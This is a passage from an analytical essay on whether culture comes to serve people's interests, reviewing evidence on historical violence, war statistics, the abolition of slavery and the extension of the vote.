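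| World, twentieth century | 75 |
| World, early twenty-first century | 8 |

On these figures, farming made violence much worse. Thomson and Halstead attribute the increase mainly to warfare, since farmers had stores worth raiding and couldn't move away from a conflict as easily as nomads could. If this is right, the spread of farming counts against the tracking claim for safety as well as for health.

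The skeleton figures involve several guesses. Thomson and Halstead started with the share of skeletons that show signs of a violent death, and raised it because many fatal wounds never touch bone. They then multiplied that share by the overall death rate to get a yearly rate of violent death. For example, if 3 per cent of a population dies each year and violence causes 4 per cent of the deaths, it kills 120 people per 100,000 each year. They used the overall death rate of modern hunter-gatherers, even for early farmers. If early farmers died younger, as their diseases might suggest, the same share of violent deaths would mean more killings each year, and 277 would be too low.

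Thomson and Halstead call the evidence from both skeletons and recent hunter-gatherers very unreliable. Of the 13,732 pre-agricultural skeletons in their sample, only 154 are more than 14,000 years old. A single site, Jebel Sahaba in Sudan, accounts for almost all of the violence in their estimate for the Palaeolithic, which ended with the last ice age. Recent hunter-gatherers are an imperfect substitute, since most live on marginal land and in contact with farmers. Rates of violence may also have differed by orders of magnitude between early groups.

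The gap between 103 and 75 is small compared with these uncertainties, and adjusting for medicine narrows it further, because twentieth-century surgeons saved many people who would have died of the same wounds in a forager camp. After allowing for this, Thomson and Halstead think it isn't obvious that foragers were more violent than people in the twentieth century. The gap between foragers and the present century is much wider, but they point out that two decades is a short sample and one large war could change the average.

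Pinker replies that critics confused two comparisons. He had compared people who live under states with people who don't, to test whether governments reduce violence. He is right about that comparison, since all four non-state groups in the table have higher rates than the twentieth century. But the table compares farmers without states with a world that also had surgeons, schools and wages, so it can't show how much of the difference states made. Early states would be a better test, and Pinker himself describes them as slave-holding theocracies that practised human sacrifice.

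### Murder in Europe

For murder, historians can count killings as well as bones. In 1278, a panel of royal judges in London reviewed the 145 killings recorded since its last visit, 25 years before. Two of the quarrels had begun after a game of chess. If about 40,000 people lived in the city, the homicide rate was around 15 per 100,000 a year. Eisner (2003), in *Long-Term Historical Trends in Violent Crime*, collected about 390 local estimates like this from more than 90 publications, and added national statistics for later periods. The averages fall steeply, though at different times in different places:

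| Period | England | Netherlands and Belgium | Scandinavia | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13th and 14th centuries | 23 | 47 | no estimate | 56 |
| 16th century | 7 | 25 | 21 | 47 |
| 1650–1699 | 4 | 9 | 12 | no estimate |
| 1750–1799 | 1 | 4 | 0.7 | 9 |
| 1850–1874 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 12 |
| 1950–1974 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| 1975–1994 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.7 |

Eisner found an average of 32 killings per 100,000 people in the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries across all the regions he covered, and 1.4 in the twentieth. Better medicine can't explain a fall this large. In seventeenth-century Castile, about 37 per cent of victims died at once and another third within a day. Even if modern hospitals would have saved half of medieval victims, the medieval rate would still be more than ten times the modern one. Medicine also did little for the wounded before the late nineteenth century,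 and most of the decline had happened by then. Many medieval killers never came to court, so the early rates could be higher than those estimated from court records.

The population estimates are a more serious problem. James Cockburn assumed that about 12,000 people lived in Hertfordshire in the late sixteenth century, but the demographer E. A. Wrigley later put the number at about 58,000. The correction cuts the county's homicide rate from 4.4 to 1.4, close to a modern rate. In Sussex, a similar correction cuts it from 10.1 to 3.0. Small towns can also have extreme rates with very few deaths. The Swedish town of Vadstena, which had only about 400 residents, reached a rate of 120 in the seventeenth century, equivalent to about one killing every two years.

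Historians have tended to trust high counts and explain away low ones, so these errors are unlikely to cancel out. Carl Hammer's homicide rate of 110 for fourteenth-century Oxford covers only four years, because he judged the records for two quieter years to be incomplete. For medieval Nuremberg, Martin Schüssler left out years without recorded killings and got rates between 20 and 65. Including the years in which the city recorded other crimes but no killings lowers the average to about 7.5. Historians also have no usable English records between about 1350 and 1559, when homicide in England is supposed to have started its long fall.

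The size of the decline since the Middle Ages is uncertain, and a drop of thirtyfold or more may be partly an artefact. A smaller decline in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries is much better supported, because it appears in several of the places with the best records. In Amsterdam, examinations of dead bodies imply a homicide rate above 20 in the sixteenth century and about 4 by the end of the seventeenth. Frankfurt's rate was 7.5 at the start of the eighteenth century, rose to 11 around the middle, and fell to 2 in the second half. Sweden's rate was only 1.3 when it began national death statistics in the mid-eighteenth century.

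Many historians explain the decline with the sociologist Norbert Elias's theory of the civilising process. Elias argued that rulers gradually stopped their subjects from using force, while trade made people depend on more and more strangers. Under these conditions people gain by controlling their tempers and thinking ahead, and over generations self-control becomes a habit that parents teach their children. For instance, a man in a village without courts who lets an insult pass may invite worse treatment, so he has good reason to fight. Once he can sue, he can walk away more safely, and eventually his neighbours may think better of him for doing so.

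Eisner finds that homicide declined especially among elites and in fights between men in public, which fits this account well. The order in which homicide fell across regions also fits, since England and the Netherlands were early commercial societies. But he notes that scholars developed most of the theories after the facts were known, and a theory chosen because it matches a trend gets limited support from that match.

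Sweden provides a more specific test, because the crown founded courts of appeal there in 1614, 1623 and 1634 to supervise local judges. Eisner reports annual homicide rates of 30 to 60 per 100,000 people for Stockholm and two other towns around 1600. The rates fell steeply from about 1620, to between 8 and 10 in the second half of the century. Better courts should have recorded more of the killings, so the true decline was probably larger than the recorded one. However, Sweden was also sending many of its young men to fight in the Thirty Years' War, and since young men commit most killings, their absence may explain part of the decline.

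The decline also reversed at times. Peter King has found that homicide rates rose between the 1820s and 1840s in the industrial towns of northern England and Scotland, which were growing fast as people moved in. Rates roughly doubled in much of western Europe between the 1950s and the 1990s, despite better medicine and richer, more capable states. So neither states nor commerce can be the whole explanation.

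### The long peace

A decline in war is harder to establish than a decline in murder because a few wars account for most war deaths, a pattern called a heavy-tailed distribution. In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, Clauset (2019) imagines Americans' heights distributed the same way, with the average still 1.7 metres. About 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone could pass thousands of the tiny people without seeing a giant, and a long period without a very large war is similarly weak evidence that such wars have ended.

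Clauset studied 95 wars between states that began between 1823 and 2003. Their recorded battle deaths range from 1,000, the minimum for inclusion, to about 16.6 million in the Second World War. For wars with more than about 7,000 battle deaths, he found that the sizes fit a power law:

chance that a war kills at least x people ∝ x^(−0.53)

Under this law, a war with ten times as many deaths is only about 3.4 times less likely (10^0.53). Of the wars that kill at least 10,000 people, about one in 39 would kill at least ten million. If wars follow such a law, several quiet decades are weak evidence about the chance of a catastrophic war.

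Clauset defined a large war as one in the deadliest quarter, with at least 26,625 battle deaths. His counts give the following pattern, with the first row worked out by subtraction:

| Start of war | Large wars | One every |
|---|---|---|
| 1823–1913 | 9 | 10.1 years |
| 1914–1939 | 10 | 2.7 years |
| 1940–2003 | 5 | 12.8 years |

He then asked how often chance alone would produce a lull like the one after 1940. He kept the start dates of the 95 wars, gave each war a size drawn at random from the real list, and repeated this many times. The risk of a large war never changes in these simulated histories, yet about 62 per cent of them contained a period of at least 64 years with five or fewer large wars. He estimated that the lull would have to last about another hundred years before it was clearly distinguishable from chance.

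Clauset's 62 per cent is the chance that such a lull occurs *somewhere* in the record, and the chance for a particular period is lower. There were 24 large wars in 181 years, or about 8.5 for every 64 years. If they started at random at that rate, about 15 per cent of 64-year periods would have five or fewer. The 62 per cent is the right figure for people who noticed the years after 1945 because they looked peaceful. Someone who already expected a change in 1945, because of the atomic bomb or the United Nations, could reasonably use the 15 per cent, but even that is too high to rule out luck.

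There have been so few large wars that the record is compatible both with no progress and with a halving of the risk. Large wars were half as frequent after 1940 as in the whole period before, but Clauset's test would take a century to confirm that drop. He accepts that the risk may have changed, though he thinks the change can't have been dramatic.

Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb also found no change, using statistics designed for extreme events and a list of conflicts that goes back to the first century. In *Only the Dead* (2019), Bear Braumoeller looked at how often conflicts started between countries that could plausibly fight each other. He found no lasting decline until the end of the Cold War, and no sign that wars had become less likely to escalate. His result weakens the case that states became less willing to use force in 1945.

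### Looking for a turning point

Other statisticians have looked for dates at which the pattern of deaths changed. A change-point analysis splits a series wherever doing so describes the data much better, with a penalty for each extra split so that not every fluctuation counts as a turning point. Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, applied a method of this kind to 95 interstate wars of all sizes, not just the largest. They found evidence that the series had changed, most likely in 1950, but the date is uncertain because an earlier analysis by Hjort alone had pointed to 1965.

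In *Change point analysis of historical battle deaths*, Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2020) looked for changes in battle deaths without assuming how many there were. They first tested their method on artificial data with heavy tails, then applied it to two lists of wars that include civil wars. In the raw figures from the larger list, they found one change just before the First World War and another just after the Second. Results from the other list were less clear but also suggested changes around these dates.

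These findings support a real decline from the level of the world wars, but they don't show that the world was more peaceful after 1945 than before 1914. By Clauset's count, large wars started about every 13 years after 1940 and every 10 years before 1914, a difference that could easily be chance. Much of the long peace may therefore reflect the end of an exceptionally violent period. Lists of battle deaths also leave out most deaths from genocide, famine and colonial rule, so they can't show whether people treated one another better.

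The result also depends on whether one divides deaths by world population. When Fagan and colleagues did this, a further change around 1994 became clear in one of their lists. Pinker favours dividing by population because it shows how likely a person was to be killed. Clauset objects that this makes sense for explaining wars only if doubling Canada's population would make a war in Yemen deadlier. World population has grown so fast that dividing by it nearly always produces a decline.

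Both sides have a point, because whether people are safer and whether they are more peaceful are different questions. Suppose a war kills a million people in a world of one billion, and two centuries later an identical war kills a million in a world of eight billion. The average person's risk of being killed has fallen from 100 per 100,000 to 12.5. People are safer, which is what matters for welfare. But they are no more peaceful, so the lower risk is no evidence that culture has become better at preventing wars.

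### The wars of 2025

Recent years have been much more violent than the start of the century. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) at Uppsala University counted 65 armed conflicts involving at least one state in 2025, according to its June 2026 release. Eight of these were between states, up from two in 2023. The 2025 figures are both the highest in UCDP's data, which go back to 1946.

Uppsala University's figures show that about 244,600 people died in organised violence in 2025: roughly 153,000 in fighting that involved states, about 76,500 in deliberate attacks on civilians, mainly in Sudan, and about 14,500 in fighting between groups such as drug cartels. PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo that uses the same data, describes nearly the same total as "battle-related", although it covers more than battles. Uppsala ranks 2025 as the second-deadliest year since the Rwandan genocide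 of 1994. Some news reports wrongly called it the deadliest. *Organized Violence 1989–2023, and the Prevalence of Organized Crime Groups*, by Davies, Engström and colleagues, reports 310,000 deaths for 2022.

The record number of conflicts is less alarming than it sounds, because the programme counts any conflict with at least 25 battle deaths in a year. The 244,600 deaths amount to about 3 per 100,000 people, whereas in 1950, the first year of the Korean War, battle deaths alone were roughly 20 per 100,000. So the world has not returned to the violence of the mid-twentieth century. But in 2025 alone, Russia's war in Ukraine killed at least 94,700 people, more than three times Clauset's threshold for a large war. The rise in conflicts between states also matters, because these wars have been the most capable of becoming enormous.

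### Culture, states or the bomb?

The great powers have not fought one another directly since the Korean War, and nuclear deterrence is the simplest explanation. If each side can destroy the other even after being attacked, neither can expect to gain from a major war. Deterrence requires no moral improvement, only leaders who want their countries to survive. It would explain why the United States and the Soviet Union fought through allies for forty years but avoided fighting each other.

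Pinker doubts that nuclear weapons did so much to prevent war. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973, though it was widely believed to have nuclear weapons, and in 1982 Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain, which certainly had them. The attackers apparently thought a nuclear response was too extreme to be likely. Countries without nuclear weapons have also stopped fighting in places where war used to be common, such as Scandinavia and much of western Europe. Trade, democracy and a growing norm against conquest could explain this better than nuclear weapons, though many of these countries were also under American protection.

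These examples show that deterrence doesn't prevent every war. They are weaker evidence about war between great powers, where the stakes are highest and a nuclear threat is most believable. The peace between great powers since 1945 is a single case, and nuclear weapons, the United Nations, closer trade and the memory of two world wars all came at about the same time, so the effect of nuclear weapons is hard to isolate.

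Even if nuclear deterrence has prevented wars, it may not have made people safer. Suppose that without nuclear weapons there would be a 1 per cent chance each year of a war that kills 20 million people, and that with them there is a 0.1 per cent chance of one that kills 500 million. War becomes ten times rarer, but the average toll rises from 200,000 to 500,000 deaths a year. People with nuclear weapons would still have about a 92 per cent chance of getting through eighty years without such a war, so they would probably see a lasting peace despite facing the greater danger on average. Thomson and Halstead cite estimates that put the chance of a great-power war in the next thirty years at about one in ten.

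The decline of murder in early modern Europe is therefore the stronger evidence for the tracking claim, because the records show it more clearly and habits of restraint probably helped people live better. But those habits seem to have depended on courts, which rulers built partly for their own benefit, since killings reduced tax revenue and feuding nobles threatened the throne. Even after centuries of government, restraint still depends heavily on political and economic conditions. Russia's homicide rate roughly tripled between the late 1980s and 1994, as the Soviet state broke down, policing weakened, the economy collapsed and drinking increased.

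## Why was slavery abolished, and could it have lasted?

The courts that helped to reduce murder in Europe also enforced the property rights of slaveholders. Most complex societies have held slaves, including Greece, Rome, Korea, the Islamic empires and many West African states. Slavery was still legal across most of the world in 1770, but no country's law allows it today. Christopher Brown, a historian of the British Empire at Columbia University, told the podcast 80,000 Hours that this change is indisputable progress, even though some people still practise slavery underground.

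Abolition is the central case for the tracking claim because the gain was enormous and the people who gained had little power. Before the eighteenth century, people had challenged particular forms of slavery, such as the enslavement of fellow Muslims or of Native Americans, but Brown knows of no organised movement against slavery itself before then.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1772 | An English court rules that a slaveholder can't ship James Somerset out of the country by force |
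| 1777–1804 | Vermont bans slavery, and the northern American states pass laws to end it, mostly gradually |
| 1791–1804 | Enslaved people in French Saint-Domingue revolt, win their freedom and found Haiti |
| 1807–08 | Britain bans its slave trade, and the United States bans the import of slaves |
| 1833–38 | Britain frees the slaves in most of its empire |
| 1848 | France abolishes slavery for the second time |
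| 1865 | The United States abolishes slavery after its civil war |
| 1886–88 | Cuba and Brazil abolish slavery |
| 1926 | Governments adopt an international convention against slavery |
| 1962–81 | Saudi Arabia, Oman and finally Mauritania abolish slavery |

### Was slavery already failing?

Eric Williams argued that slavery helped to finance British industry and that industry then helped to end slavery. In his account, British capitalists turned against the declining sugar colonies once they no longer needed them. If he was right, abolition is weak evidence of moral change, and slavery would probably have ended without a campaign.

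Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that Britain attacked its slave economy while that economy was thriving, and most historians of the subject now agree. *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (Kaufmann and Pape, 1999) reports that British ships carried 52 per cent of the captives who crossed the Atlantic between 1791 and 1805. British colonies produced 55 per cent of the world's sugar in 1805–06, and both shares were rising. In the 35 years after Britain banned its slave trade, sugar output in its West Indian colonies fell by nearly a quarter, while output in competing slave economies more than tripled. Much of the decline therefore came after abolition, and abolition probably helped to cause it.

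Slaveholders also behaved as if slavery still paid. Brown told 80,000 Hours that he could think of no case in the Americas where slaveholders gave it up because it had become unprofitable.

Wright (2020) defends a narrower version of Williams's argument, claiming that nineteenth-century industry no longer needed slavery. Cotton, unlike sugar, required no large fixed investment, so free farmers could grow it efficiently on farms of any size. About twenty years after the American Civil War began, cotton cost no more than it had before the war. If Wright is right, planters profited from a system the rest of the economy didn't need. That helps explain why manufacturers didn't have to defend slavery, but not why anyone campaigned against it. And planters in the American South valued slavery enough to fight a war that killed more than 600,000 people.

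### What Britain gave up

After banning its own slave trade, Britain spent sixty years trying to stop everyone else's. It paid some governments to cooperate, threatened others and stationed warships off West Africa. Kaufmann and Pape estimate that about 5,000 Britons died in the whole effort against slavery, mostly from disease, and that it cost Britain an average of 1.78 per cent of national income a year from 1808 to 1867.

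| Cost to Britain | Per cent of national income a year |
|---|---|
| Naval, legal and diplomatic costs | 0.05 |
| Compensation to slaveholders | 0.09 |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08 |
| Lost slave trade, including supplies sold to slave traders | 0.55 |
| Lost exports to the British West Indies | 0.54 |
| Higher sugar prices | 0.24 |
| Lost sugar shipping | 0.23 |
| Lost exports to West Africa | 0.17 |

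These items add up to 1.95 per cent, not 1.78. The difference equals the last entry, which may overlap with the supplies sold to slave traders. There is more uncertainty about the business Britain would have had if it had kept buying slaves, which makes up most of the total and which nobody could observe. The true loss was smaller if merchants found other good uses for their ships and money.

The government's own costs, in the first three rows, come to only 0.22 per cent. Kaufmann and Pape put rich countries' untied foreign aid between 1975 and 1996 at about the same level, 0.23 per cent. The campaign was costly, but the part taxpayers could see was less extraordinary than the headline figure.

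Even the lower figure counts against the idea that Britain acted to enrich itself, because Kaufmann and Pape find no offsetting gain in wealth or power. The African naval bases were thousands of miles from the valuable trade routes, and the patrols led to quarrels with France and the United States. West Indian planters favoured stopping other countries' slave trade, which supplied their competitors with labour, but they had lost their political influence by the late 1830s, when Britain was stepping up the pressure.

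Many Britons supported abolition knowing that it would cost them money. In Sheffield, 769 cutlers petitioned against the slave trade in 1789, although they expected to lose exports to Africa. In 1833 Parliament voted £20 million to compensate slaveholders, which was projected to raise taxes by 4 per cent for ten years. When opponents later tried to end the naval patrols against the slave trade, ideology was the main influence on how members of Parliament voted, according to research by Gwee and Tan described in Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025). But there were limits to what people would pay. Protecting sugar grown by free workers cost British consumers at least £5 million a year, and in 1846 Parliament voted to end that protection, which let in cheaper sugar grown by slaves.

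### How opposing slavery became useful

By the mid-eighteenth century, most Britons already thought slavery was immoral, but almost none did anything about it. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, Brown traces the abolition campaign that began in the late 1780s to the American Revolution and its aftermath.

He explained the sequence to 80,000 Hours. By the 1770s, Quakers in Pennsylvania had decided that nobody could both own slaves and remain a Quaker. Slavery existed there but was not the basis of the whole economy. In Barbados it was, and Quakers there never became important abolitionists. Then American colonists began to claim natural rights against Parliament, and the Quaker pamphleteer Anthony Benezet asked why enslaved Africans didn't have those rights too. British writers called the colonists hypocrites for owning slaves, and the colonists replied that British ships had brought the slaves.

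Neither side meant to free anybody, but each told the public that slavery was somebody's fault, whereas people had tended to see it as the way the world worked. If owning slaves was shameful, opposing slavery was a sign of virtue, and many Britons wanted to prove their virtue after losing the American colonies. Thomas Clarkson and a small group of allies turned that desire into a national campaign. The idea of natural rights was centuries old by then, so Brown gives more weight to its new political uses than to the idea itself.

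Brown describes signing a petition against slavery in a town like Nottingham as requiring almost no sacrifice. This seems to contradict Kaufmann and Pape, but both can be right, because a small loss spread over a whole country, much of it through higher sugar prices, is easy to ignore when signing a petition. Planters stood to lose their fortunes, and Parliament overcame some of their resistance by paying them compensation, while the people they had enslaved received none.

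Kaufmann and Pape also doubt that the campaigners acted mainly from concern for humanity at large. Many of the most committed were Dissenters, Protestants outside the Church of England, who saw the planters, the aristocracy and the established Church as one corrupt group, and believed God would punish England for that corruption. The three largest Dissenting groups made up only about 3.5 per cent of adults in 1807 and 6 per cent in the mid-1830s. The Dissenters won because the main parties were so evenly matched that Dissenting support could decide who governed.

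Two of the abolitionists' decisive opportunities came from events unrelated to slavery. The prime minister, William Pitt, died in 1806, and the ministers who took over had long favoured banning the slave trade. Electoral reform in 1832 then produced a Parliament much more willing to listen to abolitionists. British culture did come to serve the interests of enslaved people, but largely because this suited other people who hoped for salvation, respectability or political office.

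### Freedom by force

The philosopher William MacAskill gives the Quakers a central place in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). In *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)*, Schliesser (2022) complains that MacAskill leaves out political violence and never mentions Abraham Lincoln or Toussaint Louverture, who led the revolution in Haiti.

Haiti is the clearest case of enslaved people ending slavery themselves. In 1791 they rose against the slaveholders of Saint-Domingue, as Haiti was then called, the richest slave colony in the Americas. French officials there declared them free in 1793, partly to win their help in a war against Britain and Spain, and the government in Paris extended abolition to its other colonies in 1794. Napoleon reversed that policy in 1802 and sent an army to retake the colony. The former slaves defeated it and declared independence in 1804.

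The Haitian Revolution did not end slavery elsewhere. Planters in Cuba and Brazil expanded production to replace Haiti's sugar, and the Atlantic slave trade continued for another sixty years. MacAskill, following Brown, points out that enslaved people had resisted throughout history, so resistance alone can't explain why slavery ended when it did.

Rebels and runaways made slavery harder to maintain, and they achieved more once slavery had powerful opponents, including campaigners who made governments less willing to maintain it. After tens of thousands of enslaved people rebelled in Jamaica in 1831, the brutal reprisals strengthened the campaign in Britain, and Parliament voted for emancipation less than two years later. During the American Civil War, hundreds of thousands of enslaved people fled to the Union side, and nearly 200,000 Black men served in its forces. In Brazil, so many enslaved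 people left the plantations in 1887 and 1888 that the abolition law partly recognised what had already happened.

### Could slavery have lasted?

MacAskill argues that abolition was contingent, meaning that history could easily have gone another way. HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2023) notes that almost all current scholarship at least implies that *mass opposition* to slavery was not inevitable. This is a weaker claim than saying slavery might have survived until now. Brown thinks the unlikely step was the start of a movement against slavery, and told 80,000 Hours that abolition became far more likely once one existed. He sees no reason why slavery could not have lasted into the early twentieth century without such a movement, though he accepts that nobody can prove this.

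An event can be unlikely in any given decade and still be likely in the long run. If a lasting movement against slavery has a 2 per cent chance of starting in each decade, the chance that one starts is about 33 per cent within 200 years and about 87 per cent within 1,000. So Brown could be right that the campaign of the 1780s was a surprise, even if his critics are right that something like it would have come eventually. Their real disagreement is over whether modern conditions raised the odds.

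Some critics think industry would have ended slavery, because coerced workers are inefficient in a complex economy and machines can do the drudgery instead. Brown answers that slavery was never only a way to produce goods. Owners have used slaves as servants, soldiers and officials, and very often for sex, so slavery could have continued after it stopped being useful on plantations. Enslaved people also worked in ironworks and factories in the American South.

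Other critics think wealth, education and the spread of rights would have ended slavery. Brown rejects the argument from wealth, since the richest nations in eighteenth-century Europe were deeply committed to slavery. He finds it more plausible that wider political participation mattered, because it gave influence to people who could afford to take part in politics but not to own slaves, and who resented those who did. But the United States had both elections and slavery for more than seventy years.

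If industry or wealth ends slavery, the most developed societies should have abolished it first. Abolition didn't follow that order closely. Vermont and Pennsylvania acted against slavery before they industrialised, whereas the rich, commercial Dutch kept it in their American colonies until 1863. Societies with little contact should also have abolished slavery separately, and such cases would be the best evidence for this explanation. But Vermont, Pennsylvania and the Netherlands shared books, churches and trade, so they are not really separate cases.

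Korea is a better test because its government freed about 66,000 of its own slaves in 1801 without a Western-style campaign. Slavery there had been shrinking for decades as people fled their owners, though private slavery remained legal until reformers abolished it under Japanese influence in 1894. In Russia, the tsar freed more than 20 million privately owned serfs in 1861, after defeat in the Crimean War had convinced many officials that serfdom weakened the state. Serfdom was not quite slavery, and educated Russians knew about abolition in the West. Still, both cases suggest that bondage could weaken without Quakers or mass petitions.

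The twentieth century provides evidence on the other side. By 1944 more than seven million foreign civilians and prisoners of war were working in Nazi Germany, most of them under compulsion. About 18 million people passed through the Soviet Union's labour camps and colonies between 1930 and 1953. Both states showed that an industrial economy can use forced labour on a vast scale, though neither brought back the buying and selling of people. Only military defeat ended the German system. Soviet officials closed many of their camps after Stalin died, partly because they cost too much to run. Inefficiency may therefore count against forced labour eventually, but in the Soviet case it took more than twenty years.

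These cases make it fairly likely that plantation slavery would eventually have declined, but they give much less reason to expect that every country would have outlawed slavery by now. The victims in Germany and the Soviet Union had no political safeguard such as a vote, a free press or an independent court, and economic development didn't supply one.

### What came after

Employers and governments soon found other ways to compel people to work. Britain made most of its freed slaves work for their former owners as unpaid "apprentices" until 1838. Planters then recruited more than a million Indians on fixed-term contracts, and courts could jail those who left early. This system of indenture was still better than slavery, because contracts ended and children were born free.

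The US constitutional amendment that banned slavery allowed forced labour as punishment for crime. Southern states leased prisoners, most of them Black, to mines, railways and plantations. A company that rented a prisoner had less reason than a slaveholder to keep him alive. In 1882, about one in six of Mississippi's Black convicts died.

European governments used the fight against slavery to justify conquering much of Africa, then forced Africans to build roads and grow crops for export. France did not abolish forced labour in its colonies until 1946. Brown described arrangements like these to 80,000 Hours as "functional slavery without legal slavery".

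The International Labour Organization, a UN agency, defines forced labour as work that people do against their will and under threat of a penalty. It produces the main worldwide estimate with the UN's migration agency and the human rights group Walk Free. Their report, *Global Estimates of Modern Slavery*, estimates that 49.6 million people were in modern slavery on any given day in 2021, of whom 27.6 million were in forced labour and 22 million in forced marriages.

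The total depends heavily on what counts as slavery. Walk Free's *Global findings* calls modern slavery "an umbrella term", and few of the people it covers are property as slaves in Jamaica were. The researchers had surveys on forced labour from only 68 countries and had to estimate the rest. The total was 10 million higher than the 2016 total, but Firstpost reports that forced marriage accounted for two-thirds of the increase. It also quotes Walk Free's founding director, Grace Forrest, calling the total "undoubtedly conservative" because the data have gaps on child marriage and the worst child labour.

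Forced labour is still a vast wrong, but its survival doesn't mean that abolition achieved little. Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) says that the number of people in forced labour in the private economy grew by 8 per cent between 2016 and 2021, to 17.3 million. World population grew by about 5 per cent over the same years, so the risk to an average person rose only slightly. The 27.6 million people in all kinds of forced labour were about one in 290 of the world's population, whereas slaveholders owned about one person in three in the American slave states in 1860.

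### Whose interests prevailed?

Abolition greatly benefited enslaved people, but that doesn't make it strong evidence for the tracking claim. Slaveholding societies had included enslaved people for thousands of years and kept slavery even though those people always had an interest in being free. Slavery ended after enslaved people fought it, outsiders took their side, and political accidents gave those outsiders influence. This looks much more like enslaved people and their allies forcing a change than like a culture gradually coming to serve everyone in it.

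Leverage doesn't fully explain abolition either. Rebels in Jamaica could frighten planters, but they had no power over the cutlers in Sheffield who petitioned for them against their own financial interest. People with little power can gain a great deal when more powerful people adopt their cause, but their gains then depend on what those allies want and how much they will pay, as the 1846 vote on sugar showed.

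Forced labour today is likewise concentrated among people who can't easily bargain, such as migrants who owe recruitment fees or whose visas tie them to one employer. From 14 December 2027, the European Union will ban the sale of products made with forced labour. Human Rights Watch warns that a company that simply drops an offending supplier can leave the workers worse off, and wants the workers to help decide the remedy.

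## Why were political and civil rights extended to more people?

In the age of slavery, most free people also had no say in government. Even after the Reform Act of 1832, only 813,000 of Britain's roughly 24 million people could vote. In 1880 almost no country let women vote in national elections. Nearly every country that holds elections now lets all adults vote, at least in law, and many have laws to protect disabled people, children and gay couples.

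Explanations fall into two groups. According to leverage explanations, people gained rights when the powerful needed or feared them. According to the others, rights spread because moral outlooks widened as life became safer and richer. Industrialisation gave ordinary people more leverage and more security at about the same time, so the broad trend fits both. The most useful cases for telling them apart are those in which people had only leverage or only security.

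### Taxpayers and soldiers

The sociologist Charles Tilly argued in *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990) that many rights began as a by-product of war. A king who wanted an army needed money, recruits and horses. He could try to seize them, but people hid their grain, ran away or rioted, so it was often easier to bargain. Subjects agreed to a tax, and in return they got a parliament, a court or a promise. As wars grew larger, rulers needed more from more people, so they had to bargain with more of them. Rulers who could rely on landlords to extract what they needed from the peasants, as in Russia, conceded much less.

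Mass conscription allows a more specific test of why rulers extended the vote. *The Martial Origins of Democracy* (Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes two reasons why conscripts might gain it. Men may accept compulsory service only if they get the vote in return, or rulers may fear that armed men will turn on them. If the vote is part of a bargain, conscription should have the most effect during a war, when soldiers are risking their lives, and should bring votes for men in particular. If rulers act out of fear, the effect should be greatest just after a war, when the troops come home, and should include other democratic reforms as well.

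One study covers 47 occasions since 1817 on which a country extended the vote to poorer men. Conscription made this more likely, but only in wartime. It had no detectable effect on votes for women or on other democratic reforms. That pattern fits a bargain, in which men gained the vote in return for military service, better than it fits concessions made out of fear. But with only 47 cases, not all of them in wartime, a few countries could account for the result.

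### Why the rich might give away power

Poor people can use their votes to tax the rich, so it is puzzling that rich men gave them the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that European elites extended the vote to prevent revolution, because the poor would not have believed a promise to share wealth.

To see how their model works, suppose the rich govern a country where 90 poor people earn 10 a year each and 10 rich people earn 110 each.

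1. In most years the poor are too disorganised to revolt, so the rich give them nothing.
2. Now and then a dangerous year comes, perhaps after a lost war or a slump, and a revolution would succeed. It would permanently destroy 46 per cent of the country's income, but the poor would share the rest and get 12 each. The rich would lose everything.
3. The rich can offer to share instead. Suppose the highest workable tax is 40 per cent. If the government collects it and divides the money equally among all 100 people, each poor person ends up with 14.
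4. The poor would prefer 14 to 12, but they know that the rich will stop paying once the danger has passed.
5. The rich can therefore offer the vote. The poor are the majority, so they can set the tax every year, and the 14 becomes permanent.

The table shows average yearly incomes, assuming that people care as much about future years as about this one.

| Arrangement | Each poor person | Each rich person |
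|---|---|---|
| The rich govern and never share | 10 | 110 |
| The rich share in one year out of ten | 10.4 | 106.4 |
| The rich share in three years out of four | 13 | 83 |
| Everyone can vote | 14 | 74 |
| Revolution | 12 | 0 |

If only one year in ten is dangerous, the promise to share is worth 10.4 and the poor do better by revolting, so the rich have to concede the vote. If three years in four are dangerous, the promise is worth 13 because the rich will have to keep paying. The poor then accept it, and the rich can stay in power. So a working class that always threatens revolt may get welfare payments instead of political control. Acemoglu and Robinson think this happened in Germany, which had Europe's largest left-wing party and an early welfare state. German men could vote from the 1870s, but their parliament couldn't appoint ministers.

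Some politicians said they supported reform to preserve the existing order. Earl Grey, who introduced the bill that became the Reform Act of 1832, said he was "reforming to preserve, not to overthrow". Riots in Hyde Park preceded Britain's reform of 1867, and mass protests by workers preceded Sweden's reform of 1918. Acemoglu and Robinson doubt that Enlightenment ideas were the main cause, because educated people across Europe had known them for decades, yet Sweden and Germany democratised long after Britain and France.

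It is easy to pick quotations and riots that fit a theory, so comparisons across many countries are better evidence. Aidt and Jensen's *Workers of the world, unite!* used revolutionary events in neighbouring countries to measure how threatened European elites felt between 1820 and 1938, and found that the vote spread as the theory predicts. An earlier version of the paper found little support for the idea that economic modernisation explains the reforms. But a revolution in a neighbouring country can inspire reformers as well as frighten landlords, and this measure can't separate the two effects. Przeworski's *Conquered or Granted?* (2009) used data from the whole world and likewise concluded that the poorer classes won the vote by fighting for it.

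The evidence is weaker for the second half of the theory, that the vote guaranteed redistribution. In Britain, taxes rose from about 8 per cent of national product in 1867 to about 19 per cent in 1927, and the share of ten-year-olds in school rose from 40 per cent in 1870 to 100 per cent in 1900. But Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues later found in *Democracy, Redistribution and Inequality* that democracy does not reliably reduce inequality, though it is associated with more secondary schooling. New voters may therefore have gained more from public services than from transfers of money.

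### Why men extended rights to women

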